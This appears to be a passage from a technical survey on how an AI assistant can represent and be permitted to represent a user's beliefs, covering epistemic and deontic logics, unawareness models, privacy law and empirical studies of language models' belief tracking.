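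A user could encounter the impossible combination by reading the assistant's record of her. Suppose the record of what the assistant takes to be true of Ana has one entry, "Ana believes that this record is wrong about her", and leaves everything else open. Ana reads the record and believes that this is all the assistant assumes. Whether or not she then believes that the record is wrong, the result is a contradiction.

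Several weaker requirements avoid the theorem:

| What the designer gives up | What is still possible |
|---|---|
| "Assumes", keeping only "believes" | For every possible statement about one player, the other has a state that believes it |
| Completeness for one of the players | The assistant can assume any possible statement about Ana, but not the other way round |
| "Not" | Models complete for a language with "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes" |
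| Statements about what the players consider possible | Models complete for statements about other facts, if each player has enough states |

In the models without "not", the players can express the negation of D but not D itself. This would be a severe restriction for an assistant that has to represent what its user does not believe. Giving up completeness on Ana's side is easier to accept. Designers usually care most about what the assistant can represent about her, and if her set of states is finite, the model can be finite too. However, the model then has no state for users whose whole view of the assistant falls into one of the holes.

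*Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (Lorini, 2019) builds a universal model that contains every possible combination of the agents' belief bases, including what they explicitly believe about one another's beliefs. If the language has "believes" without "only believes", the same sentences are valid in the universal model as in belief-base models in general. Adding "only believes", which resembles "assumes", makes some sentences valid in the universal model that are not valid in general. Some descriptions can therefore be satisfied in a smaller model but not in the universal one.

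The theorem still allows an assistant to represent accurately what a particular user believes, even when she has beliefs about the assistant. The Kripke models and belief bases used for Ana's case need no change. But a specification cannot require a single model in which the assistant and the user can each have any possible view of the other as their whole view.

### Concepts a user has never met

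Suppose the shared machine takes hourly snapshots from which a user can restore erased files, and Ana has never heard of such snapshots. Let s be "a snapshot contains the results". Ana neither believes s nor wonders whether it is true. The awareness operator can represent this by leaving s off the list of sentences she is aware of. Economists have tried to represent unawareness without such a list, using only the possible worlds and arrows.

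Dropping axiom 5 looks like a promising way to do that, because the axiom has Ana believe that she has no belief about snapshots. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) use an example about Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson to show what goes wrong. If a person breaks into a house, the dog barks. If a strange dog gets in, the cat howls. One night the dog doesn't bark and the cat doesn't howl. Holmes concludes that nobody came in, but Watson doesn't notice that the silence is evidence of anything.

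The model has three worlds: *person*, *dog* and *nobody*. At *person* and at *dog*, Watson knows what has happened. At *nobody*, he considers all three worlds possible, so he does not know that a person broke in. He also does not know that he does not know this, because he considers the world *person* possible, and there he would know it. The same holds at every further level, so he seems to be unaware of the possibility that a person broke in.

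But he seems unaware of it only at *nobody*. In this model, "Watson is unaware that a person may have broken in" and "nobody broke in" are therefore the same event, because they are true in the same worlds. Watson never knows that nobody broke in, and always knows that he does not know it, so he is aware of that event. He is therefore aware of being unaware that a person may have broken in. This is absurd, because he might reasonably suspect that he is overlooking something, but he could not say what it is.

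### Three axioms and a short proof

Dekel and colleagues state conditions that a sensible notion of unawareness should satisfy. An *event* E is a set of worlds. K(E) is the set of worlds where Ana knows E, and U(E) is the set of worlds where she is unaware of E.

- *Plausibility*: if she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.
- *KU introspection*: she never knows that she is unaware of E.
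- *AU introspection*: if she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of E.

*Necessitation* adds that she always knows the event that contains every world. Together, these conditions leave no room for unawareness:

1. Suppose that at some world w Ana is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is unaware of U(E) at w.
2. By plausibility, applied to U(E), she does not know at w that she does not know U(E).
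3. By KU introspection, there is no world where she knows U(E). "Ana does not know U(E)" is therefore true at every world, so it is the event that contains every world.
4. By step 2 she does not know that event at w, but by necessitation she does.

A designer could reject necessitation, since knowing that every world is possible seems to require understanding all of them. Rathke's *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) argues that an agent with real unawareness violates necessitation anyway, so nobody can use it to refute the standard model, and proposes a revised version. But dropping necessitation is not enough, because Dekel and colleagues show that a much weaker condition also creates a problem. The condition is that if Ana is aware of something, she knows some trivial truth about it. If she is aware of q, for example, she knows "if q then q". In a standard model this is the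 same event as "if s then s", because both are true at every world. By the first three steps, if Ana is unaware of something, she does not know that event, so she must be unaware of everything, including q.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that all the worlds in the model are real possibilities, rather than descriptions of how things look to the agent. The second is that whether Ana knows a fact depends only on the worlds where it is true. The second assumption does not hold for a model with an awareness set, because the set can include "if q then q" and leave out "if s then s".

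### Several spaces with different vocabularies

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, whose journal version appeared in 2006, reject the first assumption. They use several sets of states, each with its own vocabulary. A *projection* takes each state in a richer space to the state in a poorer one that leaves out the missing facts. With q and s there are four spaces, which can describe both facts, q alone, s alone, or neither. Two of them are enough to represent Ana. An asterisk marks the actual state:

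```
SPACE FOR q AND s

  [ q, s ]*    [ q, not-s ]    [ not-q, s ]    [ not-q, not-s ]
      |
     Ana
      |
      v
SPACE FOR q ONLY

  [ q ]        [ not-q ]
```

Ana's arrow from the actual state leads to [ q ], so she knows q. The event "s" contains the states where s can be expressed and is true, and its negation contains the states where s can be expressed and is false. [ q ] cannot express s, so it belongs to neither event, and Ana does not know s. The statement that she does not know s also mentions s, so it cannot be true at [ q ] either. She therefore does not know that she does not know s, which makes her unaware of it.

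The short proof now fails at its last step. "Ana does not know that she is unaware of s" is true only at states that can express s. She still knows the event that contains every state in every space, so necessitation holds. But she knows the smaller event, where the quoted sentence is true, only when she is aware of s. Heifetz and colleagues prove that their model satisfies all three axioms, and that axiom 5 still holds for whatever an agent is aware of.

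Agents can have different vocabularies. In one example, the owner of a firm is aware that it may face a lawsuit but unaware of a possible innovation, while a potential buyer is aware of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. Each reasons about the other in their own vocabulary. Similarly, Ana's assistant could know about snapshots and know that Ana is unaware of them. Ana's beliefs about the assistant would not involve snapshots, because none of the states she considers includes the word.

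Under KU introspection, Ana cannot list the concepts she lacks, so the assistant cannot identify them by asking her for a list. It can ask "Do you know about snapshots?", but the question introduces the concept. It would have to infer her vocabulary from other evidence, such as the words she uses and which of the machine's features she has tried.

The repair does not help with r, because knowledge in these models remains closed under implication. The model also describes only knowledge, so a designer would need to extend it to represent Ana's false beliefs. Other repairs change the states themselves. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) uses a single space of partial states and avoids the theorem's conclusion by slightly weakening one of the axioms. It has operators for both knowledge and belief.

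### Why more computing power would not help

None of the three theorems depends on a limit on time, unlike an eavesdropper's failure to factor a large number. Thomason's closure and arithmetic principles fit an unbounded reasoner better than they fit Ana, so the contradiction is harder for such a reasoner to avoid. Brandenburger and Keisler's models contain no measure of time or memory. With unlimited time, Ana could work out everything that follows from her beliefs in her existing vocabulary, but that would not give her the concept of a snapshot.

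If a system fails to meet its specification because it lacks computing power, the designer can keep the requirement as a target and measure how close the system comes. If the requirement falls under one of these theorems, no system could meet it, so the designer has to change its language or principles.

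## What is an AI system permitted to know about its user's beliefs?

An assistant may be able to represent a user's belief coherently and accurately but not be permitted to. Suppose Ana believes p, that her employer's merger with a competitor was a mistake. Her assistant needs to know what she believes about the scratch folder, but it can do its work without the entry B(Ana, p), and she may not want software that her employer pays for to store it.

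A rule about this has to combine knowledge with permission. *Deontic logic*, the branch of logic that studies obligation and permission, has a standard version that again uses possible worlds. Its arrows lead from each world to the *ideal* worlds, where everything is as the norms require. O(s), read "it ought to be that s", is true when s is true at every ideal world. P(s), read "it is permitted that s", is true when s is true at one or more of them. At least one arrow leaves every world, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. A ban on the assistant's knowing Ana's opinion is then:

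> O(not K(assistant, B(Ana, p)))

### Deriving permitted messages from permitted knowledge

The combination of a logic of knowledge with a logic of permission comes from computer security. In *An Epistemic and Deontic Logic for Reasoning about Computer Security*, Cuppens (1990) used one logic for what a system's users know, a second for what each of them is permitted to know, and a third for how both change over time. He later developed the approach with Robert Demolombe, but Aucher, Boella and van der Torre (2011) point out in *A Dynamic Logic for Privacy Compliance* that the resulting logic could not be used to derive which messages a policy permits.

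Policies about messages are easy to enforce but hard to write. A filter can block the message "Ana thinks the merger was a mistake", but the assistant might still learn her opinion in pieces. Suppose her employer ran a staff survey and replaced names with numbers. One file records that respondent 17 thinks the merger was a mistake, and another lists Ana as respondent 17. Neither file alone reveals her opinion. A policy about messages would need a rule for each order in which the files might arrive, and more rules for other ways the assistant could link Ana to her number, such as someone explaining how the employer assigned the numbers.

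Aucher and colleagues describe a similar case about website logs. Their policy specifies what the recipient may know, which includes the content of either file but not what the two files imply together. A sender may send any message that doesn't violate this policy. At first the sender may send either file, but once the recipient has one, the sender may not send the other, because the recipient could then infer what the two imply together.

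*Privacy policies with modal logic* (Aucher, Boella and van der Torre, 2010) presents an earlier version of the logic, with separate operators for what the recipient knows and what the recipient ideally knows. A violation is a mismatch between the two. Because the logic can represent violations, a policy can also specify what should happen after one, for example that the sender must tell the recipient that the information is confidential. The designer must also decide whether the recipient may, by default, know only what the policy expressly permits or everything it doesn't forbid. This choice may matter more than any single entry in the policy, because a language model can form views about so many aspects of a user.

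A refusal can reveal a secret. In Aucher and colleagues' example, a recipient asks a sender whether a certain person is a secret agent. If the sender would have said "no" about anyone who was not an agent, "I cannot tell you that" means "yes". They solve this by also forbidding the recipient to know that the information is forbidden. In Ana's case it would be simpler to forbid the assistant to know her opinion either way. Its refusal to record what she thinks of the merger would then not reveal her opinion.

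Li, Gabbay and Markovich turned the idea into a logic of announcements in *Dynamic Deontic Logic for Permitted Announcements*. In their example, a company lets its branches publish employees' names but does not want the public to know the employees' email addresses. If people know how the company forms an address from a name, a branch may not publish the names, even though the public is permitted to know them. In general, an announcement is permitted if it is true and does not lead to a violation. A violation occurs when some sentence about the facts or about the recipient's knowledge is true now but false in every ideal world.

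That definition refers to infinitely many sentences. Li and colleagues prove that a program can still apply it in polynomial time if the model and its list of basic sentences are finite. The program checks whether the recipient's new state of knowledge matches one of the ideal states. Li and colleagues also show that permission to announce two things together does not imply permission to announce one of them alone. For instance, a pharmacist may be allowed to advertise a medicine along with its side effects but not the medicine alone.

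Aucher and colleagues assume that the recipient has only one source of information, but an assistant may be connected to Ana's mail, her calendar and the survey tool. Dong (2024), in *Permissible Knowledge Pooling*, considers two servers, one linking users to numbers and the other linking numbers to websites. Either may share its data with a customer, but only if the other has not already done so. Similarly, the survey tool would have to check what the mail program had already passed on before answering the assistant.

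Dong's definition of permission is too coarse for a user model, though. Under it, an agent is permitted to know a fact if it knows the fact and has at least one permissible way of knowing. The second condition doesn't mention the fact, so an assistant in a given state is permitted to know either everything it knows or nothing. The definition cannot allow the assistant to know about the scratch folder while forbidding it to know about the merger.

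### Who decides, and who has to tell Ana

Ana may want to decide for herself who can learn her opinion. Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, express several theories of privacy in one formal language. These include the "right to be let alone" that Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defended in 1890, and Alan Westin's view from the 1960s that people should control what others learn about them. Besides K, the language has three operators:

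- E(a, s) means that agent a sees to it that s.
- O(a → b, s) means that a has a duty towards b that s.
- ◇s means that s is possible.

An agent has *access* to a fact if it is possible for the agent to know it. The language has no operator for Ana's beliefs, but a designer can use "Ana believes p" as a basic sentence. Her right to keep an advertiser from learning it, held against the assistant's developer, is then:

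> O(developer → Ana, E(developer, ◇E(Ana, not ◇K(advertiser, B(Ana, p)))))

The formula is easiest to read from the inside:

1. ◇K(advertiser, B(Ana, p)) says that the advertiser has access to her opinion.
2. E(Ana, not ...) says that Ana sees to it that the advertiser has no access.
3. The ◇ in front of this says that she is able to do so.
4. The outermost part says that the developer owes it to her to make her able.

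The full version adds that the state owes it to each person to impose this duty on the developer. Markovich and colleagues base their account of duties on the work of the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who noticed that lawyers use "right" to mean several different things. A *claim-right* is someone else's duty towards you, as in this formula, and a *power* is the ability to change someone's duties.

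With the axioms Markovich and colleagues chose, however, the formula does not give Ana control. If she sees to it that the advertiser has no access, then it has none. So if she is able to do this, there is a possible situation in which the advertiser could not possibly know her opinion. But their logic of possibility is S5, in which whatever is impossible in one possible situation is impossible in all of them, so the advertiser already has no access. The developer could meet its duty only by excluding the advertiser completely, and Ana could then never choose to tell it her opinion. They call their formalisation initial and expect to revise the logic where it has counterintuitive consequences. One repair would be to use separate operators for what Ana can bring about and what the advertiser can find out.

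Some agents cannot avoid having access to a person's information. Someone who needs a helper at home cannot hide everything from the helper, and an assistant that warns Ana about her mistakes has to represent some of her beliefs. For these cases, Markovich and colleagues give the person a power to forbid the helper to make the information accessible to anyone else. In a further formula, the person can also forbid the helper to let her know about it, which would protect her from unsolicited comments.

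Another formula gives Ana a right to be told who has access:

> O(developer → Ana, E(developer, K(Ana, ◇K(advertiser, B(Ana, p)))) or E(developer, K(Ana, not ◇K(advertiser, B(Ana, p)))))

The developer must make sure Ana knows whether the advertiser has access, even if she doesn't ask. The same applies to every other agent in the advertiser's place.

In *Reasoning with Epistemic Rights and Duties*, Lawniczak, Pasetto and colleagues study a logic that instead treats the right to know as a power, meaning that the other party has no duty to answer until the person asks. Their example is Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which lets people ask whether an organisation is processing their data and for what purpose. They also represent a limit from Recital 63, which protects trade secrets and software copyright. If Ana asks how proprietary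 software works in detail, her question creates no duty to answer. They translated the logic into a form that existing theorem provers can handle and used it to reason through this example.

A power requires less of the developer, since most users will never ask. But Ana can ask only about possibilities that have occurred to her. If she has never heard of companies that buy inferred opinions, she will be told that one of them has access to hers only under the standing duty.

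### A duty to know that Ana is mistaken

Some norms require the assistant to know what its user believes. Suppose the colleague was wrong about the scratch folder, so q is false and Ana believes it. Let m be "Ana is mistaken about where her results are". If the assistant is responsible for her backups, it seems that it ought to know m. But in standard deontic logic this has an absurd consequence, which the philosopher Lennart Åqvist pointed out in 1967:

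1. The assistant ought to know m, so it knows m at every ideal world.
2. Whatever the assistant knows is true, so m is true at every ideal world.
3. Therefore O(m) is true, which means that Ana ought to be mistaken.

Bans have a similar problem. Suppose a designer holds that users ought not to be mistaken. Then m, the statement that Ana has made a mistake, is false at every ideal world, so the assistant doesn't know m at any of them and is forbidden to know it. Li and colleagues left an obligation operator out of their logic partly because it would let them express Åqvist's paradox. The version about bans remains, because under the same assumption their definition forbids anyone to announce m to the assistant.

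One way to avoid the paradox is to restrict the grammar. In Aucher and colleagues' 2010 language, O can apply only to statements about what the recipient ideally knows. The language therefore includes "The assistant ought to know m" but not "Ana ought to be mistaken." This makes the paradoxical conclusion impossible to state, but it doesn't change the underlying models, so m is still true at every ideal world.

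Dong instead defines "ought to know" so that the assistant ought to know m when this conditional holds: if it knows that m is false, it also knows that it has no permissible way of knowing. Dong notes that this avoids the paradox. But an assistant with no idea whether Ana is mistaken satisfies the condition automatically, because it doesn't know that m is false. For the same reason, it also ought to know that she is not mistaken, so the definition is of little use here.

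A better solution, which Markovich and colleagues take from a 2008 paper by Joris Hulstijn, is a duty to know *whether* something is true:

> O(K(assistant, m) or K(assistant, not m))

At an ideal world the assistant now knows whether m is true, so nothing follows about whether Ana ought to be mistaken. Since m is actually true, the assistant can fulfil the duty only by knowing m. The right to be told who has access has the same form, so it does not imply that the advertiser ought to have access.

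The drawback of a duty to know whether Ana is mistaken is that the assistant has to find out what she believes even when she is right. If the duty covered every topic, the assistant would have to monitor all her beliefs, so the specification should list the few topics where her mistakes would have serious consequences.

### False attributions

The requirement that knowledge be true also weakens the ban on knowing Ana's opinion. Suppose the assistant concludes that she thinks the merger was a mistake, but she supports it. B(Ana, p) is then false, so the assistant doesn't know it and complies with the ban. It might still word its messages as if she opposed the merger, or pass the entry to her manager.

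Researchers had a reason to write these policies in terms of knowledge. Aucher and colleagues assume that the sender never lies and is the recipient's only source, so whatever the recipient concludes is true. They note that if the sender could lie to protect a secret, the recipient would have only a belief. An assistant that guesses at Ana's opinions can have false beliefs about her even if everyone is honest, so the ban has to govern what it believes:

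> O(not B(assistant, B(Ana, p)))

This also covers a lucky guess, which a designer might not count as knowledge even though it is correct.

For third parties, the designer can adapt a formula from Cuppens and Demolombe's logic of confidentiality. As Li and colleagues report, that logic is about whether users are permitted to know that a *database believes* something. The corresponding ban for Ana is:

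> O(not K(advertiser, B(assistant, B(Ana, p))))

Here, what the advertiser knows is the content of the assistant's record about Ana. It can know this even if the record is wrong about her, so the ban applies whether or not the record is accurate.

Replacing knowledge with belief is another way to avoid Åqvist's paradox. "The assistant ought to believe m" does not imply that m ought to be true, because beliefs can be false. A designer could write "if m, then O(B(assistant, m))". This duty arises only when Ana is mistaken, so an assistant that fulfils it is right about her. But the paradox returns if the designer also makes accuracy an obligation, as in O(if B(assistant, m), then m). The assistant would then believe m and be right at every ideal world, so m would again be true at all of them. Accuracy is therefore better written as a separate condition on the assistant's actual representations,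 outside the scope of O.

A ban on belief doesn't stop an assistant from assigning a probability just below the threshold for belief. Under the 0.75 threshold that Ying and colleagues used for "believes", an assistant could give B(Ana, p) a probability of 0.7 and still comply, although an advertiser or a manager might find that estimate very useful. A stricter rule could forbid the assistant to use what it knows about Ana to adjust the probability from the one it would assign for any other employee.

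### What the assistant counts as knowing

Antignac and Le Métayer (2014), in *Privacy by Design*, consider the standard knowledge operator unsuitable for reasoning about privacy because it makes the assistant logically omniscient. Systems often protect a value by storing a *hash* of it, a code that is easy to compute from the value but hard to reverse. On the standard account, someone who knows the hash also knows the value, or at least which values are possible. Suppose the survey file labels each answer with a hash of the employee's name. If no two employees share a hash, the assistant counts as knowing Ana's opinion as soon as it stores the file, even if it never tries to find out whose answer is whose.

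Antignac and Le Métayer therefore add a second operator, X, a form of algorithmic knowledge that covers only what an agent can work out. The designer lists the values each agent can receive, compute or check, and the rules it can use to draw conclusions. For example, an agent may infer that two values are equal if their hashes are equal, and may accept a statement from an agent it trusts. X(assistant, s) is true if the assistant can derive s in this way. X is not, in general, closed under logical consequence. But like knowledge, it applies only to truths, so it does not cover false attributions either.

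The result depends on whether the list is complete. Suppose the designer assumes the assistant cannot reverse a hash and doesn't list any way for it to compute one. According to X, the assistant cannot know whose answer it has. But if 200 people work at the company and the assistant can run code, it can hash all 200 names and compare the results with the labels in the file in a fraction of a second. A limit on the number of inference steps has a similar weakness. If the limit is n and Ana's opinion is n + 1 steps from the data, the assistant complies with the ban even though one more step would reveal her opinion.

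A designer can reduce this risk by using different standards for bans and duties. A ban is safer if it covers everything the assistant could derive with any tool it might plausibly acquire, whereas only what the assistant has already derived should count towards a duty to know. Antignac and Le Métayer keep both K and X in their language, so a specification could use K for the most sensitive bans and X for duties. However, bans written with K would also cover some data that no one could exploit in practice, including data behind sound encryption.

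Neither operator covers probable conclusions. Suppose Ana asks for help with a letter that criticises the merger. She might be drafting it for a colleague, so even a logically omniscient assistant would not *know* her opinion from this request. A language model might still attribute the letter's opinion to her. A ban therefore has to cover the beliefs and probabilities that the assistant forms from such evidence, as well as what it can deduce.

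### How people react to inferences about themselves

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to judge inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The researchers' tool extracted facts from each person's messages, then used a language model to infer things the messages did not state. It sorted the inferences into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals.

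After exploring the results, each participant chose one inference from every category, and the tool added the remaining inference it rated most sensitive. Participants rated these 12 inferences on five-point scales, then gave interviews and sketched who should have access to what. One participant had only 11 inferences to rate, so the total was 215.

Most reactions were curious rather than upset, and the average comfort rating was 4.0, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for the 23 inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising. For these, they tended to ask more about how the system could have known than about whether it should.

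Participants rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 as accurate but uncomfortable. If their judgements of accuracy were right, a ban that applied only to knowledge would have covered fewer than half of these uncomfortable inferences.

Monteiro and colleagues sort the participants' concerns by the stage at which they arise. The first stage is generation, when the system draws an inference. People objected when the tool treated a task they had given it as a statement about them. One participant had brainstormed about acting for a business class, and the tool listed acting as an interest. Another had pasted in a job description, and the tool recorded one of its details as a fact about the applicant. Ana's letter about the merger could lead to a similar mistake. The researchers suggest showing users each new inference with the messages it was drawn from, so that they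 can accept or reject it before the system uses it.

At the retention stage, participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, such as a lasting habit inferred from a single request, and to keep some accurate ones from going any further. They also wanted inferences useful only within a particular chat or task to expire afterwards. A permission limited to "may know" or "may not know" cannot express these preferences. Cuppens's temporal operators could at least express an expiry date.

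The differences were largest at the transmission stage. The table shows average comfort with three uses of an inference, on a scale where 5 is the most comfortable.

| Recipient and use | All inferences | Relationships | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to choose advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Third-party tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

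Participants said they had chosen to deal with the platform but had made no agreement with the other recipients. This fits Markovich and colleagues' formula for unavoidable access, in which the assistant may hold the information but the user can forbid it to pass the information on. But the questions paired each recipient with a particular purpose, so the ratings can't show whether participants objected to the recipient or the purpose. Markovich and colleagues deliberately leave context out of their formulas, so a specification based on the rating study would need to add both.

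The study is small and exploratory. The participants lived in the United States, and most were young and very familiar with AI. They judged the output of the researchers' tool, which may differ from what ChatGPT infers or stores. None of the six categories is specific to beliefs, so the study does not show how people would feel about an assistant that recorded their opinions or mistakes.

### Inferred beliefs in EU law

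For some kinds of belief, EU law sets limits that do not depend on users' comfort. Article 9 of the GDPR, as adopted in 2016, prohibits processing personal data that reveals someone's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that this prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. It therefore covers false attributions, which a ban on knowing users' beliefs would not, because a false attribution is not knowledge. Ana's view of the merger is probably not a political opinion in this sense, so it would get only the GDPR's general protection for personal data.

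The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a narrower ban. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that categorise individuals based on their biometric data, such as images of their faces, to infer characteristics that include political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs. The ban would not normally cover an assistant that inferred Ana's religion from the content of her messages, because what she writes is not biometric data, but Article 9 of the GDPR would still apply.

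## Do language models represent users' beliefs in a way that can be checked against a specification?

An auditor can read a belief base directly, but to check a language model the auditor needs a map from the model's outputs or internal activations to sentences such as "the user believes p". The auditor also needs evidence that the mapped states guide the model's behavior. Otherwise the model could pass the check and still treat Ana as if her beliefs were different.

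An apparent violation of the specification can come from an error in the map or in the assistant. Suppose the map indicates that the assistant represents Ana as believing r, but she does not explicitly believe it. If the assistant actually represents her as having missed r, the auditor has misread it. If the map is correct, the assistant has violated a specification that allows this representation only when she explicitly believes r. The auditor therefore has to test the map before concluding that the assistant is at fault.

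### Four standards for reading a belief

One kind of map is a *probe*, a small model that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four standards for when to call a state found this way a belief. A state can meet these standards to different degrees. They apply to the model's own beliefs about the world, such as whether Paris is in France. Each standard has to change when the belief belongs to the user, who may be mistaken or inconsistent.

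| Standard | The model's own beliefs | The model's representation of Ana's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | They are mostly true where the model should know the answer | "Ana believes p" is mostly true when the map reports it, whether or not p is true |
| Coherence | They roughly obey logic or probability theory, and rephrasing a sentence makes no difference | The reports about Ana do not contradict one another, but the beliefs they attribute to her may |
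| Uniformity | The same way of reading them works across subjects | It also works across users, and for both true and false beliefs |
| Use | The model uses them as beliefs when it produces its output | They affect how the model treats Ana, but not what it takes to be true about the folder |

A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it detects. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and reported high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned some property that coincided with truth in the original sentences. A probe for a user's beliefs could easily fail in a similar way. Most of Ana's everyday beliefs are true, so a probe that detected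 only whether p is true would usually be right about whether she believes it. A good test therefore includes falsehoods she believes and truths she does not believe. It also requires someone to know what she believes, which is easy for a character in a story and hard for a real user.

Coherence is too weak to identify beliefs, because many other properties obey the laws of logic just as well. It can also be too strong a requirement for a user's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein want a sentence and its rephrasing to get the same result, but Ana may accept "if q then r" without recognising the same content in another form. The map should treat "Ana believes q" and "q is one of Ana's beliefs" alike, but requiring it to treat all logically equivalent beliefs alike would bring back part of the assumption that Ana is logically omniscient.

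There is some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones can differ between positively and negatively phrased statements, even when both are about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence, since better methods may find a common pattern that simple probes miss.

Researchers test whether a model uses a state by editing it and checking whether the output changes as it should. An auditor could edit the state that supposedly represents "Ana believes r". The edit should change the assistant's answer to "Should you warn Ana?" but not its answer to "Will the restart erase the results?"

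### Asking the model what the user believes

The simplest way to check how a model represents a user's beliefs is to take its answers at face value. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested models' answers with KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and the model chooses between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The correct answer is "yes" even if X is false. The 15 models averaged 54.4 per cent on false beliefs stated in the first person, compared with 80.7 per cent when the belief was someone else's.

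Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), an interview with co-author James Zou, gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the 10 per cent figure is a myth instead of answering "10 per cent".

The journal version of the study appeared in November 2025 and covered 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the study, compares models released before GPT-4o in May 2024 with GPT-4o and later models. The older models were 38.6 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and the newer models were still 34.3 per cent less likely. For beliefs of the form "Mary believes that...", the loss of accuracy on false beliefs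 was 15.5 per cent in the older models and 1.6 per cent in the newer ones. The newer models could report Mary's false beliefs correctly, so they probably had some way to represent a false belief.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) found a better explanation, which is that the models answer a different question. They gave ten open-weight models 1,000 KaBLE statements, half true and half false, using "believe" and 17 other expressions in its place. Averaged across the models, accuracy on true statements minus accuracy on false ones was 28 percentage points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and −14 for "I seriously doubt".

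These gaps make sense if the models are often checking whether X is true. When X is false, a model that does this will tend to answer "no" to "Do I vaguely remember that X?" and "yes" to "Do I seriously doubt that X?", because a false statement deserves doubt. The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. Another language model labelled a sample of the chains of reasoning and classed 42.9 per cent as mainly fact-checking. On false statements, these chains led to the correct answer 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for the rest.

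To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required or forbade it. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on false statements.

| Expression | No instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
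| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

Adding one sentence of instruction removed many of the errors, so the models could often identify the user's belief but had not reported it. However, the correct answer to every question was "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from the instruction making the models more likely to agree.

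To guard against this, Nguyen and Salim ran a second experiment in which they reduced each model's attention to the statement while it answered, and also asked it whether the statement was true. In one model, answers about the user's belief improved while answers about the facts hardly changed, which is close to the pattern the standard of use requires. The other nine models showed small, mixed or no effects. The study did not include closed frontier models, and each test was a single exchange.

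If the assistant confused the two questions, Ana could lose her results. The restart will erase them, so an assistant that checked whether r is true, instead of whether Ana believes r, would answer "yes" and say nothing.

### Writing out everyone's beliefs

A model can also answer one question correctly and still misrepresent other beliefs. In the story about Sally and Anne, it may correctly answer that Sally will look in the basket but wrongly record that Sally believes Anne thinks the marble is in the box. The *OmniToM* benchmark detects such errors by having the model write out each character's beliefs before labelling them. It contains 895 stories and 22,343 labelled beliefs.

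Models did much better at labelling beliefs than at finding them. The best labelling accuracy was 85.95 per cent. The best score for finding beliefs was 61.63 per cent on F1, a measure that falls when a model misses beliefs on the reference list or adds beliefs that aren't on it. The main difficulty was working out which facts each character had access to. The reference lists came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model the researchers chose after comparing several models' annotations with human ones for 21 stories. A score so obtained measures agreement with that model's annotations, some of which may be wrong.

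*OmniToM* uses the labels "explicit" and "implicit" differently from Levesque. In the benchmark, a belief is explicit if the story states it and implicit if the reader has to infer it from hints, but the character has the belief in both cases. Levesque's implicit beliefs include conclusions that the person has never drawn, such as Ana's r. A model could therefore get every label in the benchmark right and still be unable to represent a conclusion that someone has failed to draw.

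### Telling a teammate only what they need

An auditor can also look at how a model uses its view of someone's beliefs. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models in a text game with a rule much like the one Ana's assistant follows. Players watch objects go into containers, and some players leave the room and come back. At the end of a turn, one player has to name the contents of a container. Before that, the model may tell another player something or ask for information, either of which loses half a point, or pass with no penalty. If the model's teammate is about to answer, the model should tell them the contents when they have a false belief and pass when they are already right.

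The models saw each of the game's 26 scenarios ten times, with different objects and containers. When models had to act without writing out their reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The best recent models did as well as the ten human participants at judging what others knew or believed. Without written reasoning, models also often told their teammate something the teammate already knew. The best models were almost perfect when they could write out their reasoning.

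Ackerman also made the scenarios harder. Adding events that did not affect anyone's knowledge had small and inconsistent effects on models that answered without reasoning, but adding changes in what someone knew or believed lowered those models' scores. This suggests that the successful models were keeping track of people's beliefs, though it doesn't show what form the representation took.

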